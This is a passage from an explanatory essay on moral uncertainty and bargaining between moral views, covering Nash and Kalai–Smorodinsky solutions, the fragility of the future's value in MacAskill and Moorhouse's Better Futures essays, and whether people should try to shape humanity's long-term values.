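Threats that people do carry out could be far worse. Suppose that 1 per cent of all resources go towards producing whatever someone else most wants to prevent. Forethought calculates that this lowers the value of the future by only 2 percentage points if good and bad outcomes count equally. If bad outcomes count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good that the other 99 per cent could do. This is a reason to prevent threats even if that requires large sacrifices.

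Laws against extortion could help, but they require a definition of a threat. By one natural test, Alice is threatening Bob if he would be better off had she never existed. Mistreating animals to put pressure on Bob counts as a threat by this test, while merely refusing to help him usually does not. But what Bob would have had without Alice depends on which resources were his to begin with, and views may differ about that as much as they do about the best future. Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

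### Bargaining between theories in one person's head

One person can also feel torn between moral views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories such a person finds plausible as parties to a negotiation. The person's confidence in each theory determines its bargaining power. Their formula raises each theory's gain to the power of that confidence and then multiplies the results.

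Real negotiators can at least try to predict what would happen if they failed to agree. Theories do not negotiate, so there is no such fact to predict about them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore look for a disagreement point, the outcome assumed if bargaining fails, that leads to sensible advice. It could be the worst available result by each theory's standards, the expected result of a lottery to decide which theory to follow, or the result of doing nothing. They don't find any of these uniquely compelling.

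When the worst results are used as the disagreement point, the method tends to favour compromise. Suppose one option is worth 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, a second has those values reversed, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. The method selects the third option whenever the person's confidence in each theory is between 30 and 70 per cent. It can also prevent a theory that the person barely believes from determining the choice merely because the stakes are astronomical on that theory. But an unlikely theory can still determine the choice if disagreement would be disastrous on the likelier one.

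The advice also depends on which decisions the theories bargain over together. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal confidence in total utilitarianism and in common-sense morality:

| Jenny's choices | Value to utilitarianism | Value to common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
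| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions at once, each gets its preferred option in the decision with the higher stakes for it, so Jenny lets two die and works to prevent extinction. If they bargain over each decision separately, she tosses a coin each time. Tossing coins has an average value of 0 on each theory, compared with 9 for the joint bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious objection to bargaining, because nobody can consider every decision in their life at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

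Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right grouping includes whatever plans a person can decide on now, so it is not arbitrary. Jenny can easily decide on both actions together. This answer is reasonable for one person but harder to apply to a society, because what a society can decide together depends on its institutions, which people can change. A parliament that settled population policy and the rights of digital minds in one law might reach a different compromise from one that debated them years apart.

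Their own proposal, which Plant (2022) had developed less formally in *Wheeling and dealing*, treats the theories as traders in a market, each with a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's confidence in it. The disagreement point is the outcome if the person spends each share as its theory recommends. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in a theory that favours deworming children and 40 per cent confident in one that favours local soup kitchens would divide a donation 60 to 40, because no trade between the theories would be better according to both.

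The theories depart from this division only when a deal would benefit both. Suppose that Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which tells her to fund fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create people and tells her to fund contraception. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the two theories value her donation at

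10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Splitting the money between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories. Spending it all on malaria nets is worth 3 on both and gives the largest product, so Jane should do that. This is the same deal that Rebecca and Christopher made, with Jane's two theories in place of the two people.

Proportional shares give the disagreement point a clearer rationale than the other candidates, but they don't suit choices that Jane cannot divide. One version of the theory replaces shares of money with lottery tickets. Someone who is 10 per cent confident that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. In another version, the person should choose the option most likely to win the lottery.

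Proportional shares also don't help much when a question is indeterminate, because they require a degree of confidence in each answer. People who think that nothing settles the exchange rate might weight all the permissible rates equally, but the two even-handed weightings in the previous section would give the vast future either 11 or 56 per cent of the resources. The mathematics of bargaining has a similar limitation. It can settle a dispute between people who have already decided what they value, but it can't help them decide, because it applies only when every party has definite values that obey expected utility theory. This excludes anyone whose values don't rank the two futures and anyone who follows Buchak's theory of risk.

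In an earlier version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one way of averaging over moral theories. In the version published in 2024, they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior, as Kaczmarek and colleagues report.

### Whether the procedure is itself open

When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a fair lottery gives the loser a reason to accept the result, even though the opposite result would have been just as good. A fair bargain might justify a choice between the two futures in the same way. People who lost out could not say that the chosen future was determinately worse or that anyone had ignored their values.

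Bargaining works only if there is no better answer to find. If one future really is better, people need a procedure that combines their judgements about which one it is, because a compromise between their preferences might miss it. Forethought points out that these two kinds of procedure can lead to very different results. So people who disagree about whether there is a better answer may also disagree about what a good procedure would do.

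A bargain can also be fair to the parties and terrible for everyone else. Chickens, future people and most digital minds will not take part in the negotiation, so their interests will affect the bargain only if a negotiator cares about them. An agreement that would make many beings miserable does not become acceptable because every negotiator prefers it. At most, a fair procedure can justify a choice among outcomes that are not determinately wrong.

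Even within those limits, there is more than one fair-looking procedure. The main rival to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which rejects the condition about removing deals that nobody would have chosen. The reason, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain, is that the best result a party could hope for may affect what it can reasonably expect, even if it was never going to get that result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. For the two groups of planners, the vast future's share of the resources would be:

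| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Neither future comes about | 12.5% | 38% |
| Each group gets the value of the future it likes less | 50% | 50% |
| Each group uses what it controls, and the vast-future group controls 80% | 80% | 80% |

The disagreement point affects the result here more than the choice between the two solutions does. Both solutions take a disagreement point as given, and neither determines which disagreement point is fair. The last row is the most realistic if each group already owns its resources, but then the result just repeats the existing distribution of power.

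People have less reason to argue about which bargaining solution to use when they have more to gain from trade. In the swap between nearby and distant resources, the Nash solution gives the two views 0.9 and 0.99, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 0.905 and 0.945. Either result is much better for both views than the 0.5 they started with.

The two groups of planners have good reason to argue about which procedure to use, because the vast future's share of the resources in the table ranges from an eighth to four-fifths. They could bargain over the choice, but that negotiation would need its own disagreement point. They might agree more easily before they knew which future they would favour or how much power they would have. Once they know both, each group can work out which procedure would suit it best, and the more powerful group can refuse to negotiate under any other.

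## How much of the future's value depends on the open questions

One group's share of the resources can range from an eighth to four-fifths, so it matters how much of the future's value depends on that share. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the Better Futures essays, that almost all of the value could be at stake. They think a future could be free, peaceful and rich and still lose most of the value it might have had because people got one moral question wrong.

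### How one mistake could cost most of the value

The essay uses a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and a "best feasible future", roughly the best outcome in 10,000, is worth 1. It defines the values in between by comparing futures with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5.

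Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), their summary of the essay, they admit that their intuitions strongly favour a guarantee of this future over a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but they conclude that the intuition is wrong.

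They first argue that such a world could have a serious flaw that nobody living in it would notice. If people owned digital minds as they now own software, those minds might be much worse off than they could have been. If digital minds could vote, they might soon outnumber everyone else, and on views that give special weight to distinctively human values, this outcome could also lose almost everything worthwhile. Some environmentalists might also want most of the reachable universe kept as a nature preserve, which other people would consider a colossal waste. On many such questions, no option is safe on every reasonable view.

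The essay models this fragility by treating the future's value as a product of independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Adding factors quickly makes good futures rare:

| Number of factors | Average value | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
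| 5 | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

With five factors, a future better than three-quarters of the alternatives is worth only 0.034. Fewer than 2 per cent of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

These results depend heavily on the number of factors, which the model does not specify. A critical review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, points out that with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth a vanishingly small fraction of the best. About 66 factors would bring the average down to 10⁻²⁰ of the best. The review also objects that no factor can be negative, although a future full of suffering could easily be worse than extinction. Simply allowing negative scores would not fix the model, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a future that is bad in two ways could be rated good.

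Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the discussion of the summary. He argued that if value is that fragile, people who correct one mistake will still have made many others, and the future will still be an extreme failure. He thinks there is more to gain by protecting futures in which better reasoning and bargaining get things right systematically. MacAskill replied that this is true if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five.

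The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent, but a society that handles one moral question carefully will probably handle others carefully. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would be 1/6, or about 0.17. That is more than five times the average with independent factors, even though each factor's own average is unchanged. The model therefore illustrates well how one failure can spoil a future, but it is poor evidence of how often that will happen.

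### Easygoing and fussy views

In its second argument, which does not rely on the product model, the essay calls a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if only a narrow range do. The test for fussiness assumes that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it is. A view is fussy if a mostly-great future is very unlikely under that assumption, say less than 1 per cent.

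Views that put no upper limit on value, such as total utilitarianism, are usually fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, people would also have to use most of those galaxies for almost exactly the right thing.

A view with an upper limit on value is easygoing only if it puts a fairly low limit on the difference that *humanity* makes. People could then get close to that limit with fewer resources. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably so small that each extra galaxy adds almost as much as the one before, so the view has nearly the same implications as one with no limit.

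Even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose the view scores them separately, the two scales are symmetrical, and common-sense utopia in one star system gets halfway to the upper limit. One star system's worth of suffering would then get halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that filled 10²² star systems, with bad lives in just one of them, would not be mostly great.

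If the view subtracts the bad from the good first, it becomes easygoing but has another odd result. If a future contained a million galaxies of suffering and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance them exactly, adding one star system of common-sense utopia would turn it from no better than extinction into mostly great. In the discussion, one commenter suggested avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this would work, but said the view would probably favour human extinction, because very bad futures have no matching limit.

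Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be correct, but fussy views also have implications that are hard to accept, which makes this conclusion less decisive. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate, MacAskill considered a choice between a guaranteed utopia and a 10 per cent chance of one twenty times as large, with extinction otherwise. He found it problematic to prefer the gamble, as a view that puts no limit on value does. He called the whole subject "a mess" and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

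Perhaps, then, nothing settles whether value has a limit. The essay illustrates how much this matters by giving common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on two views with a limit and 0.0001 on a view without one. If all three views are permissible, it is indeterminate whether that utopia has most of the value that was possible or almost none of it.

The essay treats the three views as possibilities to be uncertain about, and compares two policies. The cautious one has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split equally between the best future and extinction. The ambitious one has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. The essay's illustrative numbers give these expected values:

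| View | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Upper and lower limits | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999 |

Averaging these numbers makes the cautious policy much better. But the average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, which the essay calls an arbitrary choice. A second way of putting the views on a common scale makes the policies almost equal, and a third makes the ambitious one much better. People who think that nothing settles which view is correct don't need a common scale to see that neither policy is determinately better, but this leaves open which policy they should choose.

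### Estimates of the future's value

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if nearly every future falls far short of the best, the future's expected value need not be close to zero, because people may deliberately aim at the best one. Engineers similarly produce working aircraft even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. MacAskill thinks that partial convergence and trade are likely enough to raise the expected value comfortably above 1 per cent of the best future's value, at least if we set aside the risk of vast suffering. His best guess, assuming that humanity survives this century, is 5 to 10 per cent.

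MacAskill uses a figure of 10 per cent to illustrate what such an estimate implies. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, guaranteeing survival would add only 2 per cent of the value of the best future, because it would remove a 20 per cent chance of losing a future worth 10 per cent of the best one. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent, 36 times as much.

That ratio depends on which moral views are permissible. If the default future were a common-sense utopia, and its value were 0.8 on a view on which value has an upper limit, guaranteeing survival and perfecting the future would each add 16 per cent. So if it is indeterminate whether value has an upper limit, it can also be indeterminate whether survival is a much smaller problem than the quality of the future or an equally large one.

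This affects the case against Maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill and Guive Assadi published in January 2026, argues that many other ways of helping are comparable in value to reducing existential risk. The argument depends partly on how good the best possible futures would be. If the futures in which humanity survives differ mainly in ways that can't be ranked as better or worse, those differences give people less reason to depart from Bostrom's rule.

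Other estimates are much lower than MacAskill's. In the symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, guessed that a spacefaring civilisation would achieve about 0.0001 per cent of all possible value. He thinks that later generations will have to make very fine choices about what to create, and that at most a handful of other people share his exact values. When MacAskill asked how likely others were to come to agree with John, he supposed a 1 in 30 chance that ethics leaves few such choices open and that, if so, 1 in 20 powerful people would reach his view. That would give people with his values about 1/600 of the resources, more than a thousand times his original figure.

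John said he was making these numbers up, but they show how the estimate depends on how many questions reflection leaves open. MacAskill says ethics has "free parameters", such as exactly which experience is best, that reflection may leave unsettled if there are no objective moral truths. Suppose there are three, each with ten possible settings, and only one setting of each is any good by a person's standards. Someone else's choices would then satisfy that person one time in a thousand. With six parameters it would be one time in a million, which is John's 0.0001 per cent.

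### What is lost when futures are incommensurate

All these estimates assume a complete ordering, in which, of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. The essay calls this "a very substantive assumption" and leaves it to later work. Without it, there may be no best feasible future to measure the others against.

Suppose the planners choose the small future. If one excellent life is worth 50 modest ones, they have lost half of the available value, but if it is worth 500, they have lost nothing. So they have not determinately lost anything, and the same would be true if they had chosen the vast future.

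The result is stranger if the planners split the resources between the two futures and waste 1 per cent. As before, at every rate, one future or the other is better than the split. On Broome's account, it is determinately true that the planners could have done better, although neither future is determinately better. On Raz's or Chang's account, each future is determinately *not* better, so the planners have lost only the resources they wasted.

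We can also add an open question to the product model. Suppose that four of the five factors have determinate scores, and that the fifth depends on a choice between two kinds of society. On one sharpening, the first kind scores 1 and the second scores 0.1. On another, the scores are reversed. Neither choice determinately loses value. But if the other four factors fall from 0.9 to 0.5 each, the future loses about nine-tenths of its value on both sharpenings. So people who accept that the fifth question is open still have strong reason to get the other four factors right.

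Indeterminacy is less reassuring if a question has many permissible answers and, under each, only a narrow range of futures has high value. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of experience, and a different one is the only valuable kind under each answer. Filling the universe with one kind achieves all the possible value under one answer and none under the other 999. Dividing the universe equally among all the kinds achieves a thousandth of the possible value under every answer.

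It is doubtful that anyone's values have this structure. John mentions that people's values might be determinate only over the earthly things they know. Someone like that might be unable to rank a galaxy of one exotic experience against a galaxy of another, but they might not care intensely about either, so they would have little to regret whichever came about.

### When each side judges by its own values

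If value is relative to the valuer, however, each group's loss is determinate, because each group has a definite standard for measuring it. By its own standard, the small-future group loses 80 per cent of the available value if the vast future comes about, and the vast-future group loses half if the small one does. But the same future then has a different value by each standard, so the future has no single expected value.

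If a million groups with fussy, unlimited values divided the universe equally and had nothing to trade, each would get about a millionth of what it wanted. MacAskill told John that he always expects subjectivists to be this pessimistic and is confused that they never are.

One explanation is that most people want less than John does. Lukas Gloor said in the symposium that common-sense utopia appeals to him because it lets existing people carry on with their lives, and many of them have goals that don't need many resources. For someone who wants only that, a future that John considers nearly worthless could be nearly perfect. MacAskill expects his own values would be closer to common sense if reflection did not converge, in which case he would have less to lose.

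Another participant, Michael St Jules, who rejects objective moral truths, expects lasting disagreement on questions including population ethics, what counts as conscious, and attitudes to risk. He expects more agreement that unnecessary suffering is worth preventing when doing so requires little sacrifice. If he is right, people with different values could still agree about some of the worst losses.

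### Whether influence over values would last

If people can't settle a question by reflecting, those who care about the result might try to influence people's starting values. Andreas Mogensen worries that the effects of such efforts probably won't last, because societies' values keep changing, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill answers that some values may soon become locked in, for instance if advanced AI enforces institutions indefinitely or if whoever first settles a star system can defend it forever.

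Indeterminacy is another reason to expect lasting effects. People who reflect well should eventually correct a false belief about a question that has an answer, but they have no such reason to change a preference between two incommensurate futures.

The earlier random-walk model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a campaign moves someone's starting view by 10 units. If reflection removes 1 per cent of the distance from a shared point in each unit of time, about 3.7 units of the campaign's effect remain after 100 units of time and almost nothing after 1,000. With no shared point, all 10 remain on average. But after 10,000 units of time, chance alone would move the view by about 125 units, so the campaign's effect would last but would not determine where the view ended up.

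Bargaining power has a more predictable effect. When two parties divide one unit by the Nash solution, raising one party's disagreement payoff by 0.1 raises its final share by 0.05. Bargaining power should not affect the result of a procedure that reliably finds the correct answer in this way. If an agreement permanently allocates galaxies, a small advantage at signing could affect the division for as long as the galaxies exist.

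*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that MacAskill shows that some events this century could have persistent effects, but not that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. The objection is even stronger for an open question, because someone who permanently shifts humanity from the small future to the vast one makes an enormous change that isn't determinately an improvement.

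### Whether people should try to shape starting values

The same review concludes that people should work on survival if the future will almost certainly converge on correct moral views. If it almost certainly won't, they should try to make sure that their own views determine the future. If the odds are in between, they should encourage reflection.

The second piece of advice doesn't follow if the question is indeterminate. People who believe that neither future is determinately better have no impartial reason to impose the one they prefer. The advice makes more sense if value is relative to the valuer, because people then have reasons, by their own standards, to promote what they value. But so do their opponents. If two equally powerful groups each spend a tenth of their resources on influence and their efforts cancel out, each ends up controlling 45 per cent of the original total instead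 of 50, so both would do better by agreeing not to compete.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give another reason not to seek power. In their example, someone increases their share of global power a hundredfold, starting from one billionth. If nobody's values converge, this raises the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if that person controlled everything. If values converge broadly, and the future after survival is worth 10 per cent of the best possible future, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds as much value. They think a person can probably raise that chance by more, so it makes sense to act mainly on the assumption that values converge.

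This is a good argument against one person seeking power, but a weaker one against a large group that already has some power. It also treats convergence as all or nothing. People might expect reflection to settle how to treat digital minds that are clearly suffering but not how many minds to create. They could then encourage reflection on the first question while still competing over the second.

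John described attempts to change humanity's long-term direction as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. If a question has an answer, people can defend their influence by giving reasons that others can check, but those reasons eventually run out when the question is open. Someone who keeps pushing after that has to rely on something else, such as repetition, social pressure or control over what children learn.

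Yet nobody can entirely avoid influencing other people's starting values. Parents and schools shape children's values, and companies already have to decide how AI systems will respond to moral questions. It seems legitimate for them to pass on values that people can later examine and give up. It is much harder to justify making one permissible answer permanent, or hiding that others exist. A useful test is whether people would accept the same method from a group that favoured the opposite future.

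People can also work on improvements that don't require a choice between permissible answers. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a questioner suggested that society should look for ways to improve its situation instead of aiming for an ideal future it will probably miss. Moorhouse replied that the two approaches often lead to the same priorities, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. He also warned that a future could contain far more joy and freedom than the world has ever known and still be worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one.

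The overlap is partial, because some improvements raise the open questions again. In the discussion of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a commenter argued that improving the future is more robustly good than ensuring survival, because survival might lead to a bad future. Ben West replied that this becomes much more complicated in practice. Giving digital minds rights could protect them from harm, but it could also leave humans with little power. Preventing digital minds from suffering would be an improvement on any view that counts their suffering as bad, but deciding how many votes they should have requires a judgement about how much they count and how many of them there are.
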